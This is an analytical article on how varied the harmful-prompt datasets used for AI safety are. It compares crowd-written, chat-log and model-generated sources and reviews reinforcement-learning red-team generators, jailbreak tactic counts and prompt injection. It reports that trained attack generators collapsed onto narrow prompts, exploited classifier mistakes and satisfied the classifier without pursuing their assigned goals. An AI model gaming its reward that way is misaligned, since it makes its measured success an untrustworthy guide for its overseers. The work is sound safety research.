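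Filtering can remove more variety when researchers repeat it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated several rounds of generating data and keeping only what resembled a narrow reference set. In one simulation, a measure of the spread of rare values fell from about 2.0 to 0.24, but it stayed near its starting level when the simulation kept all the data. A single harm filter will usually have a smaller effect, but many safety datasets reuse prompts from older ones, so some prompts have passed through several filters.

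### Even categories, uniform wording

Quotas can make a model-generated collection look very diverse by category even when its sentence patterns are repetitive. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts in each of 19 categories. Its effective number of categories is 19, the maximum. If the generator uses the same three sentence patterns in every category, with shares of 66%, 24% and 11%, the effective number of patterns is only 2.3. A guard model could learn to recognise the patterns and do well on the whole dataset without learning much about the 19 kinds of harm.

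Neuwinger and colleagues' dataset is an extreme case of deliberate reuse. They expanded 2,500 harmful prompts from Rao and colleagues' training set into 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. A language model replaced the harmful terms with blanks, translated the sentences and wrote two paraphrases of each. It then filled the blanks in each version with up to five sets of new terms.

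About 70% of the terms in the harmful prompts are distinct, and no term accounts for more than 1% of them in any language. But each language has at most 7,500 sentence frames, because every original prompt has only three versions. Counting distinct terms would therefore make the prompts look much more varied than counting distinct sentences would. Neuwinger and colleagues found that adding more paraphrases or more sets of terms brought diminishing gains. Language models also wrote most of the harmful prompts in Rao and colleagues' training set, so they had probably written many of the frames before the expansion began.

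The design suits the dataset's main purpose, safety training in many languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues found that training on the dataset made models more resistant to attacks. But its 1.8 million prompts are not independent examples of what people might ask.

The extra context in PKU-SafeRLHF has a similar limitation. Adding a situation to a short request may make it more specific, but the model that supplied the context also wrote most of the original prompts. If that model tends to produce certain situations, they will recur in the additions. Ji and colleagues' analysis of how the categories overlap can't detect this repetition, because prompts can cover separate subjects and still use the same phrasing.

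### How much the remedies help

The simplest remedy is to ask for several prompts at once. A model that always gives the same answer to a single request may still produce a varied list, because it has to avoid repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each. They argue that a model trained to give typical answers will produce a typical list if asked only for a list, but can approximate the full range of the base model's answers if also asked for probabilities. They compared the methods on several tasks, using the same total number of answers for each method.

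| Task and measure | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes: variety rated by people, from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems: same rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories: same rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Questions with many valid answers: share of answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Mathematics: accuracy after training on generated problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

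A plain list gave most of the improvement for jokes and factual questions, while the probabilities added more for poems and stories. The mathematics result is the most relevant to dataset makers because it measures whether the generated data are useful for training. The models scored 32.8% before training, so training on problems generated one at a time lowered their average score.

The benefit also depends on the model. Asking GPT-4.1 for a list of poems left diversity at 10.6%, while also asking for probabilities raised it to 15.2%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the list alone raised diversity from 10.2% to 21.4%, and asking for probabilities added only one more percentage point.

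*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently compared the original Verbalized Sampling instructions with a simple request for all possible answers, and the simple request did better. On questions with many answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the possibilities with the simple request and 78% with Verbalized Sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. A dataset maker should therefore try asking for a plain list first, although neither study generated harmful prompts. A list of five also doesn't solve the problem if the model returns nearly the same five each time. Continuing one conversation and asking for more partly avoids this, because the model's earlier answers stay in its context.

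Another popular remedy is to ask for each prompt from a different persona, such as a landlord and then a student. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simpler version, telling models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the embeddings spread across, rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The wording seems to have changed more than the ideas, though this is uncertain because a larger share of the answers fitted no single idea. Using a different persona for each prompt might work better, because each persona would have its own circumstances.

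A finer list of categories should have a more predictable effect. If a generator produces an effective number of 2.3 ideas for fraud, splitting fraud into ten equally large kinds with 2.3 ideas each would raise that number to 23. This optimistically assumes that the ideas don't overlap between kinds and that the generator is equally repetitive within each, but even part of that increase would be a large improvement. The method takes little work beyond writing the list, but the collection still contains only the kinds of harm that the researcher thought of.

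Real chat logs can supply ideas that the researcher would not have had. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, used requests from seven existing datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, to guide a model in writing a million new ones. For each new request, the model was given a web page, made up a person with a reason to use the information, and wrote that person's request. The result ranked first among the synthetic datasets they compared for both variety of vocabulary and Vendi score, a measure of diversity based on similarity.

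This is encouraging, but the requests were ordinary, and the comparison did not show whether they were as varied as real users' requests. Several parts of the method could have helped, including the web pages and a final step that selected requests from each topic. The real examples also did not represent all users. Of the 690,000 requests left after cleaning, Zhu and colleagues kept only the 29,000 that met all seven of their criteria for challenging tasks. A similar filter for harmful requests would remove many of the short and unclear ones that make logs useful.

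Rao and colleagues made more limited use of logs. They had GPT-4 extract jailbreak tactics from harmful messages in the two public logs, then used combinations of these tactics to rewrite model-generated prompts. This process produced about half of the model-written harmful prompts in their training set. The rewritten prompts have some of the variety of real users' wording, but the underlying requests still come from the researchers' 13 categories.

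### Whether newer generators still collapse

Models tested in 2026 still repeat themselves when given a simple instruction. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models newer than those in *Artificial Hivemind* and found a mean similarity of 0.805 between a model's answers to the same request, close to the original result. Their stricter baseline applies here too, so the figure doesn't mean the answers contained only one idea.

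*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), the largest recent test, examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 current open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive when the request was for a common form and subject, but their diversity approached that of human poems when the request was especially rare or unusual. The paper concludes that the models can write varied poems but usually don't, and advises people who want variety to make unusual requests.

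If the same is true of harmful prompts, better models alone won't fix the lack of variety in a dataset built from instructions such as "write a harmful request about fraud". Instructions that specify an unusual fraud, a particular victim and a believable reason for asking should produce more variety. But someone has to supply those details, and a researcher who has never met a fraudster may be no better able to do so than a crowdworker.

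## What happens when the generator is rewarded for successful attacks

Dataset makers can also train a generator by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The generator writes a prompt, a target chatbot answers it, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is. That score is the generator's reward, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. This addresses a weakness of generators that only follow instructions, whose prompts often fail to get a harmful answer.

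The training also makes the prompts less varied. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a smaller model to attack OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Before training, 1% of the smaller model's prompts succeeded, and the mean pairwise distance between prompts was 0.24. After it was trained with a reward only for success, 96% succeeded, but the distance fell to 0.02, so the model was writing nearly the same prompt every time.

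Rewarding a generator for successful attacks pushes it towards whichever prompts score best, even if it almost never wrote them before this training, whereas preference training pushes a chatbot towards typical text.

### How a reward changes the mix

If training maximises only the average reward, the generator does best by writing the highest-scoring prompt every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to that objective. As in preference training, developers usually penalise the generator for moving away from the starting model, which reduces the pressure to repeat one prompt but does not remove it.

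Let p0(x) be the probability of prompt x under the starting model, r(x) its reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − b Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p0(x)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another gains nothing, so r(x) − b ln(p(x)/p0(x)) must be the same for every prompt. This leads to the formula given earlier for preference training, in which the best policy is proportional to

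p0(x) exp(r(x)/b).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and describes it as tilting the starting model by the reward.

Suppose a generator writes three families of prompts, with the starting shares and rewards below. At b = 0.1, the exponential factors are about 1.2, 20 and 403. Multiplying each factor by its family's starting share gives 1.10, 1.81 and 4.03, and dividing these products by their sum gives the new shares.

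| | Reward | Starting share | Share at b = 0.1 | Share at b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.02 | 90% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Family B | 0.3 | 9% | 26% | 2% |
| Family C | 0.6 | 1% | 58% | 98% |
| Effective number of families | | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Average reward | | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

With the stronger penalty, the reward makes the collection more varied by making two families that the starting model rarely wrote more common. Halving the penalty raises the average reward by another 0.16 but narrows the collection almost entirely to family C.

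When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward have a large effect on each family's share of the generated prompts. If two families have rewards of 0.60 and 0.55 and the penalty coefficient b is 0.01, training multiplies the ratio of the first family's share to the second's by about 148.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the generator cannot collapse under such a penalty, because every option the starting model allows keeps some probability. This is formally true, but the probability can be too small to be much help to someone building a dataset. At b = 0.05, family A makes up about one prompt in 1,200, so a dataset of 1,000 prompts might well contain none.

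The penalty also can't add variety that the starting model lacks. If all three families had the same reward, the exponential factor would cancel out and the shares would stay at 90%, 9% and 1% for any b. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty or equal rewards, the target distribution of training tends to be concentrated already.

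Actual training may not reach the best policy, and can end up with an even narrower one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained eight randomly generated toy models with pass-or-fail rewards. In all eight, nearly every output eventually passed, but the entropy of the outputs fell towards zero. On planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept declining without a penalty. Adding a penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy in training.

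### How much variety the generator loses

Some researchers train the generator and the target in turn, so that the target learns to refuse the latest attacks. When Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the generator still settled on a narrow set of approaches. They tested two remedies that make the generator's choice of each next word less predictable, but a generator can vary its words a lot while repeating the same idea. One remedy increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant approach unchanged.

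*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a later replication, measured the loss of diversity in three training runs with a different target. Each run had 24 updates to the generator and 12 to the target. After every update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours from AdvBench. Tava calculated the mean pairwise distance between prompts for the same behaviour and divided it by the untrained generator's figure, so a value of 1 means no loss of diversity. Success is the share of behaviours for which the generator's first prompt worked against the target as it was before training.

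| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Same, for prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Diversity rose before it fell in two of the runs. It reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second in run 2. This matches the example above, in which a moderate tilt spreads the output by making rare families more common. But the first updates used very few successful prompts, so the rise could also reflect unstable training.

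The size of the final loss of diversity is less certain than the close agreement between the runs suggests. Tava decided when to stop after seeing the results of update 22, when the confidence intervals in all three runs were below 0.75, the threshold set in advance for a loss of diversity. The measure fluctuates, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in run 1, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss. Tava also never used the behaviours reserved for a final test. However, the evidence for a decline doesn't depend on the last few measurements. Diversity fell fairly steadily with the number of updates in every run, and by about a third in the much larger set of prompts written during training.

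Prompt length accounts for some of the loss. The prompts grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer prompts had more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing prompts of similar length removes about a fifth of the measured loss. Most prompts were still not near-duplicates at the end, although the share that were rose from 5% or less to between 13% and 21%.

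Tava also used a program to assign each successful prompt to one of seven broad strategies or to "other". Only run 1 clearly narrowed by this measure, with its effective number of strategies falling from between 2.7 and 4.7 in the first 20 updates to about 2 in the last four. The other two runs showed no such drop, so their generators seem to have written more similar prompts within strategies rather than abandoned most strategies, although the automatic labels are rough.

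The replication did not include a run with a fixed target or a different reward for comparison, so it shows that this kind of training can reduce diversity while attacks become more successful, but not which part of the procedure causes the loss of diversity.

### Collapse into one hazard category

Tava assigned the behaviours in advance, so the generator could not drop a subject altogether, as a generator that chooses its own subjects can. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, trained generators with several earlier methods and sorted the prompts with Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta with 11 hazard categories. The examples they give from each earlier method all fall into one category, which was non-violent crime for two methods and privacy for the third. The third method is designed to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of maximising it, but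 that change alone did not spread its examples across categories.

Two of the earlier methods scored fairly high on the usual measure of diversity, mean pairwise distance, although most of their prompts stayed within a few categories. Yun and colleagues therefore added a categorical distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same category and 1 for two in different categories. Its average over all pairs is the share of pairs whose categories differ. Six equally common categories would give an average of about 0.83, and a single category would give 0 however varied the wording was.

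Their own method periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts found so far, which removes the generator's reward for writing more of them. It then resets the generator to its starting state and restarts the search, keeping the prompts from every round. The resulting collection covered 6 of the 11 categories. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra training of the target added only 6% to the total time.

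Bullwinkel et al. and Tava also updated their targets, but their generators still narrowed. The reset may explain the difference, because it restores the full variety of the original model, which a narrowed generator would otherwise have to recover. The studies also measured different things, and none tested the reset separately.

The six categories are weaker evidence than they seem. Each earlier method is represented by only six example prompts. One of the six examples for the new method is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which Llama Guard 2 classified as specialised advice but few safety policies would forbid.

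A cross-test gives better evidence of breadth. Yun and colleagues trained target models to refuse one method's prompts, then attacked them with another method's. Averaged over four small models, about 28% of the new method's prompts succeeded against models trained on prompts from the best earlier method. Only 0.2% of the earlier method's prompts succeeded against models trained on the new method's. The new method's prompts evidently include attacks that the earlier method's lack, whatever their categories.

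### Rewards for novelty

A more direct remedy is curiosity-driven red teaming, a 2024 method that also rewards the generator for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues compared it with rewarding success alone and with their own methods. They trained three generators with each method and counted a prompt as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the answer.

| Method | Mean pairwise distance | Success |
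|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Added reward for novelty | 0.08 | 69% |
| Goals drawn up first | 0.11 | 89% |
| Goals first, and a reward for differing from its own earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% |

The novelty reward increased diversity but made training unreliable. The standard deviation of its success rate across the three generators was 42 percentage points. Beutel and colleagues also found that the prompts it produced looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though the distance between them was higher. Yun and colleagues tested the same kind of reward, and it was one of the two methods whose examples were all about non-violent crime.

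One reason is that the novelty reward weakens as the history grows. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the reward depends on average similarity to all earlier prompts, a generator can keep earning it by repeating an unusual prompt. Suppose the generator has written 10,000 prompts and its next one has an average similarity to them of 0.2. After 100 copies of that prompt, its average similarity to the whole history is only about 0.21, so the next copy earns nearly the same reward as the first. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours. After 16 copies, the next copy's neighbours are all identical to it, so its novelty reward is at its minimum.

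A generator can also earn a diversity reward without producing new ideas for attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to do this, and they introduced a penalty for length. In their last method, the generator makes several attempts at the same goal and is rewarded for making each attempt different from its previous ones. A variant that rewards only differences in style, not subject, increased the measured variety of style, but attack success fell from 86% to 79%.

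Adding a diversity term can make training fail. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) rewarded a generator for differing from a set of prompts that the untrained model had written. In one set-up, the successful prompts were more diverse than the untrained model's. The generator also succeeded more often on kinds of attack that were not in the training data, and slightly less often on kinds that were. In the set-up that had performed best without the diversity term, adding the term made training collapse, and the generator rarely succeeded.

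Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the failure. They ran each set-up only once. They also gave success and diversity equal weight, and different weights might prevent the failure. Finding good weights takes more training runs, as it does for any method that adds rewards together.

### Goals drawn up before the attacks

A dataset maker can also decide before training starts what the prompts should be about. In the three-family example, asking for a third of the prompts from each family would keep the effective number at 3 whatever the penalty. The tilt would still affect the mix of prompts within each family, but not the balance between families. The average reward would be lower, about 0.31 compared with 0.59 at b = 0.05, because the generator would have to keep writing prompts that seldom work.

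Beutel and colleagues took their goals from the harmless part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. A language model turned each crowd-written prompt into a goal and a test of whether an answer met it. They gave the generator one goal at a time and rewarded it for meeting the goal and for staying close to an example. In the table above, diversity rose from 0.02 to 0.11, while success fell only from 96% to 89%. Presumably, much of the added variety comes from the crowdworkers, and so does a preference for familiar crimes.

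The method depends on the generator pursuing its assigned goals, which it mostly did not do. Half of the success reward came from the moderation classifier and half from the test for the specific goal, and the generator learned to satisfy the classifier largely without pursuing the goal. By the goal-specific tests, success was 15% instead of 89%, and only 3% for the methods that also rewarded differences from earlier attempts. Labelling these prompts by their assigned goals would greatly overstate the collection's coverage.

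The conflict between the two rewards seems to be the cause. Beutel and colleagues also trained generators to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in web pages or other material that a model reads. No general classifier can detect whether these work, so the goal-specific test was the only measure of success. When the goals were drawn up first, diversity was 0.21, close to the untrained model's 0.23, and success rose from 2% to 32%.

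Padmakumar and colleagues' results also suggest that varied instructions can prevent most of the loss of diversity. They trained their generator on 36,220 instructions, each naming a goal and a specific example of it. Without any diversity reward, its success rate on the kinds of attack used in training rose from 34% to 85%, while its successful prompts were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Among the trained generators, the more successful ones also tended to write more diverse prompts.

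### A threshold instead of a maximum

Most of these methods give the generator a higher reward when the classifier rates the target's answer as more harmful. A dataset maker usually needs only prompts that get a harmful answer, so a score of 0.96 may be no more useful than 0.83. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a threshold for the average score. Training gives more weight to success when the average is below the threshold and less when it is above, which leaves the generator freer to vary its prompts.

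The table compares the diversity of successful prompts from this method and from curiosity-driven red teaming at similar success rates. The target was a small chatbot based on GPT-2.

| Success rate | Distance: novelty reward | Distance: threshold | Vendi score: novelty reward | Vendi score: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 87% | 0.360 | 0.378 | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| About 69% | 0.363 | 0.391 | 0.084 | 0.123 |
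| 44–49% | 0.355 | 0.402 | 0.083 | 0.128 |

At the highest success rate, the threshold method improved mean pairwise distance by 5% and the Vendi score by 45%. This comparison is fairer than most because it matches success rates, and a generator that seldom succeeds can easily look diverse. Some of the gain comes from the nearest-neighbour reward. At the lowest success rate, adding that reward to the older method raised its Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102, about 40% of the way to the threshold method's 0.128.

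Lowering the threshold cut the success rate from 87% to 49% and raised the Vendi score, which measures variety, by only 16%. That may still be worthwhile for a dataset maker who can easily discard failed prompts.

A generator trained to maximise the score can also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues rescored the answers with a second classifier that was not used in training. The success rate fell sharply for the generator rewarded only for success, and fell less for the threshold method.

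Even with these remedies, the generator gets no reward for a harm that the classifier does not recognise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their original classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more subjects, their generator began to write prompts about cybersecurity, a category it had not found before. The two older methods did not find this category even with the new classifier.

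## Direct comparisons of the three sources

A study that measures several sources in the same way gives better evidence than figures from separate studies, because a difference between sources can't come from a change of classifier or category scheme. The few such studies show fairly convincingly that jailbreak prompts from chat logs use a wider range of tactics than typical crowd-written prompts. They don't establish which source covers the most subjects, because in some studies the samples differed in size or only the log prompts were filtered, and in others the log prompts were mostly harmless.

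### Jailbreak tactics

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) compared sources by how many distinct jailbreak tactics they contained, meaning ways of phrasing or framing a request that might get it past a model's refusals. The researchers read about 200 prompts from the two public logs and described 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched each prompt for these tactics and for new ones, which it defined. A program then merged tactics with similar definitions.

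The table shows some of the results. The last column is the number of distinct tactics divided by the number of prompts.

| Collection | Prompts | Tactics in an average prompt | Distinct tactics | Distinct tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (log) | 8,981 | 6.9 | 3,903 | 0.43 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (log) | 7,873 | 5.5 | 2,526 | 0.32 |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 500 | 1.8 | 66 | 0.13 |
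| Safe-RLHF (safety-training set) | 500 | 2.1 | 84 | 0.17 |
| PAIR (language model) | 400 | 4.6 | 162 | 0.41 |
| TAP (language model) | 398 | 4.7 | 149 | 0.37 |
| DAN (jailbreak texts people shared) | 666 | 6.6 | 510 | 0.77 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. PAIR is an automatic method in which a language model writes an attack and revises it based on the target model's answer.

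The paper concludes that the logs contain the richest set of tactics. The raw counts are poor evidence for this, because the log samples are 16 to 22 times as large as those from HH-RLHF and PAIR. Dividing by the number of prompts doesn't fully correct for this difference, since the number of distinct tactics grows more slowly than the sample. The first few hundred prompts contain most of the common tactics, and later prompts mostly repeat them.

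Suppose a collection of 1,000 prompts has 20 common tactics, each used in 100 prompts, and 200 rare ones, each used in a single prompt. It has 220 distinct tactics, or 0.22 per prompt. A random sample of 100 prompts will contain practically all the common tactics and about 20 of the rare ones, for a total of about 40, or 0.40 per prompt. By this measure, the sample looks almost twice as diverse as the collection it came from.

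Ecologists solve this problem with rarefaction, which compares random draws of equal size. If a collection has N prompts and k of them use a particular tactic, the probability that a draw of m prompts includes it is

1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up this probability for every tactic gives the expected number of distinct tactics in the draw. The calculation needs only a count of how many prompts use each tactic, which the researchers must have had, but the paper does not report it.

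The published totals give a lower limit on the number of distinct tactics in a smaller sample, because the number per prompt cannot rise, on average, as a sample grows. A random sample of 500 WildChat prompts would therefore average at least 217 or so distinct tactics, about 0.43 per prompt. The limit for LMSYS-Chat-1M is about 160. Both are well above the 66 in HH-RLHF, so sample size can't explain the gap between the logs and the crowd-written prompts.

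The comparison with PAIR is closer. A draw of 400 prompts would contain at least 174 tactics if taken from WildChat and at least 128 if taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with PAIR's 162. WildChat therefore covers more tactics than PAIR, probably by a wider margin than these figures suggest, while LMSYS-Chat-1M could cover more or fewer. Neither log is certain to cover more than the DAN collection, which has 510 tactics in only 666 prompts.

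A bigger problem is that only the log prompts were filtered. The researchers took them from single-turn conversations that OpenAI's classifier had flagged, sent each one to a model with light safety training, and kept those that drew a harmful answer, in order to remove plain requests and leave the jailbreaks. The HH-RLHF prompts were simply sampled, and some are barely harmful. The counts therefore compare selected jailbreaks with ordinary crowd-written prompts. A fairer test would apply the same filter to both sources and then draw equal numbers of prompts from each.

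Even then, the comparison would depend on whether the draws contained equal numbers of prompts or equal numbers of tactic uses. The average WildChat prompt contains 6.9 tactics and the average HH-RLHF prompt 1.8. The 500 HH-RLHF prompts use 66 distinct tactics a total of 884 times. By the same reasoning as before, 884 random uses from WildChat would include at least 55 distinct tactics. Because that minimum is below 66, it doesn't show that WildChat is ahead. The logs' advantage could come largely from combining more tactics in each prompt rather than from greater variety among the tactics used.

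Prompt length may contribute to this. Zhao and colleagues report in the WildChat paper that user messages average 296 tokens in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These averages cover all messages, not just jailbreaks, but a longer prompt gives GPT-4 more to label. Some of the 35 initial tactics are also very broad, such as asking politely and adding instructions about style, which people do in many harmless messages.

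The method may also favour the logs because the researchers drew up the initial list of tactics from log prompts, although GPT-4 could add new ones. GPT-4 could also have described one tactic in two ways that the program failed to merge, and larger samples would contain more of these duplicates. The two logs have 5,688 distinct tactics between them, so only about 741 occur in both. Either each log has many rare tactics that the other lacks, or many of the rare tactics are duplicates with different definitions.

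Role-play was one of the most common themes among the tactics in the chat logs, whereas Ganguli and colleagues found no role-play attacks in their crowd-written data. This evidence of a difference in kind does not depend on how many prompts the researchers sampled from each source or how finely they divided the tactics.

The same paper has a better-matched comparison, though language models wrote both sets of prompts. PAIR and the paper's new method each rewrote the same 159 harmful requests. PAIR used its usual procedure, and the new method gave a model tactics taken from the logs. Against the chatbot Vicuna-7B, PAIR's successful attacks contained 27 distinct tactics and the new method's contained 55. Against GPT-4, the counts were 29 and 39. Some of the gap may again come from sample size, because the new method was better at finding several successful attacks for the same request and so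 probably had more to count.

Mean pairwise similarity across all successful attacks on Vicuna-7B was nearly the same for PAIR (0.530) and the new method (0.527). Most of those pairs were attacks on different requests, and the requests were the same for both methods. Among the first five successful attacks on a single request, the similarity was 0.79 for PAIR and 0.72 for the new method. A comparison of sources can therefore miss a difference in wording if it averages over many subjects.

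### Subjects in samples of similar size

Weidinger and colleagues come closest to comparing the range of subjects at equal sample sizes. They drew the same number of conversations at random from each collection, then sorted them into 20 clusters. The totals they report range from 3,165 to 3,976, but the differences are too small to matter much.

In these samples, Anthropic's crowd-written attacks were spread about as evenly over the clusters as the conversations that users had flagged, but they covered very different subjects. Adding up the smaller of the two collections' shares in each cluster gives a measure of their overlap, which is 100% for identical distributions and 0% for collections with no cluster in common. The overlap here is 30%.

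Paid workers wrote both Anthropic's attacks and those in STAR, Weidinger and colleagues' own collection, yet the two sets overlap by only 41%. Giving workers different instructions and recruiting different people seems to have changed the topics almost as much as switching from paid workers to ordinary users. A result from one crowd-written dataset is therefore weak evidence about crowd-written prompts in general.

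These figures are a limited comparison of harmful prompts. Most of the flagged conversations were not attempts at misuse, and the study had no model-generated collection. The clustering used a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which discards much of their detail, and the twenty clusters are too broad to show whether one source covers more kinds of fraud than another. That would require finer categories and larger samples, since a rare kind of fraud might not appear at all among 4,000 conversations.

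### Benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, have little in common with ordinary chatbot traffic. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench's 520 prompts, which a language model generated, and HarmBench's 400 prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. She measured similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and by embeddings.

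| Average similarity | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and log queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the log queries. The two methods gave similar results, so this finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one embedding model.

However, almost any single-purpose collection would give a similar result. Five hundred recipes would also resemble one another more than they resemble a random sample of chatbot messages. Kaur points out that the log sample represents ordinary use, and that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks. The figures therefore don't show that model-generated prompts differ from the harmful prompts in a log.

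Kaur measured an average similarity of 0.055 between the sampled queries and the benchmark prompts, but a rough calculation shows that this figure reveals little about whether the benchmarks match real misuse. About 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain a flagged message. If 5% of the sampled queries were harmful and as similar to the benchmark prompts as those prompts are to one another (0.19), and the other 95% had a similarity of 0.048, the average would be 0.055. If the harmful queries were no closer to the benchmarks than the rest, the average would be 0.048. The averages for a benchmark that matches real misuse and one that does not could therefore differ by only 0.007, which would be easy to overlook.

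Kaur also measured the distance between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the log (0.014 to 0.020). She interprets this as a sign that both benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region. If she means that both cover the same narrow region, the distances don't fit well. They also suggest that results on one benchmark may not carry over to the other.

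She considers a large public collection of real attacks a higher priority than bigger benchmarks. Until one exists, the flagged messages in the public logs could serve as a rough substitute. A much more direct test of the three sources would use the same embedding model to compare equal-sized samples of flagged log prompts, crowd-written prompts and AdvBench prompts.

### Categories in SORRY-Bench and a chat log

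A 2026 study of how chatbots refuse requests assembled a large pool of harmful prompts from chat logs and used the same guard model to sort both the pool and a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The benchmark's proportions were chosen deliberately.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten existing safety datasets into 44 topics. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were common, while self-harm was only about a third as common as fraud. Crimes involving animals and violations of privacy were also rare. They therefore built *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark with ten prompts per topic, and wrote many new prompts where the older datasets had too few. Only 26 of its 440 prompts were identical to ones in the older datasets.

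The figures pool all ten datasets, so the imbalance can't be attributed to one source. But self-harm is also scarce in both public logs and in Anthropic's crowd-written attacks, so its rarity isn't limited to one collection method.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, needed 200 harmful prompts. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to sort prompts from SORRY-Bench and LMSYS-Chat-1M into 14 categories. The log pool contained 19,829 English prompts from single-turn conversations that both Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's classifier had flagged, and it was heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation.

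Their final selection does not show the pool's real proportions. They first took ten prompts from each category, 140 in all, using SORRY-Bench where possible and the log to fill any gaps. They then added 60 prompts from the log, with a limit of 25 prompts per category in the whole set. The published table combines the log prompts from both steps into one total. All the SORRY-Bench prompts are among the first ten in each category, so subtracting their number from ten gives the number of log prompts that filled gaps there. The other log prompts are the 60 added later.

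| Category | SORRY-Bench | Log, to fill gaps | Log, additional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 8 | 2 | 15 | 25 |
| Sexual content | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Hate | 10 | 0 | 14 | 24 |
| Sex-related crimes | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Defamation | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Violent crimes | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Privacy | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Code interpreter abuse | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
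| Elections | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Intellectual property | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Non-violent crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Specialised advice | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 132 | 8 | 60 | 200 |

The numbers from SORRY-Bench are nearly equal because of the quota, so they don't show what its makers tended to write. The 60 additional prompts are more informative. Of these, 44 (73%) fall into three categories, and seven categories have none. The effective number of categories is 5.7 out of a possible 14.

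The limit of 25 per category made the log look more varied than it is. Child sexual exploitation and sexual content both reached 25, and hate reached 24. Without the limit, these categories would probably have taken some of the 16 places that went to sex-related crimes, self-harm, defamation and violent crimes. The true effective number for the pool is therefore probably below 5.7.

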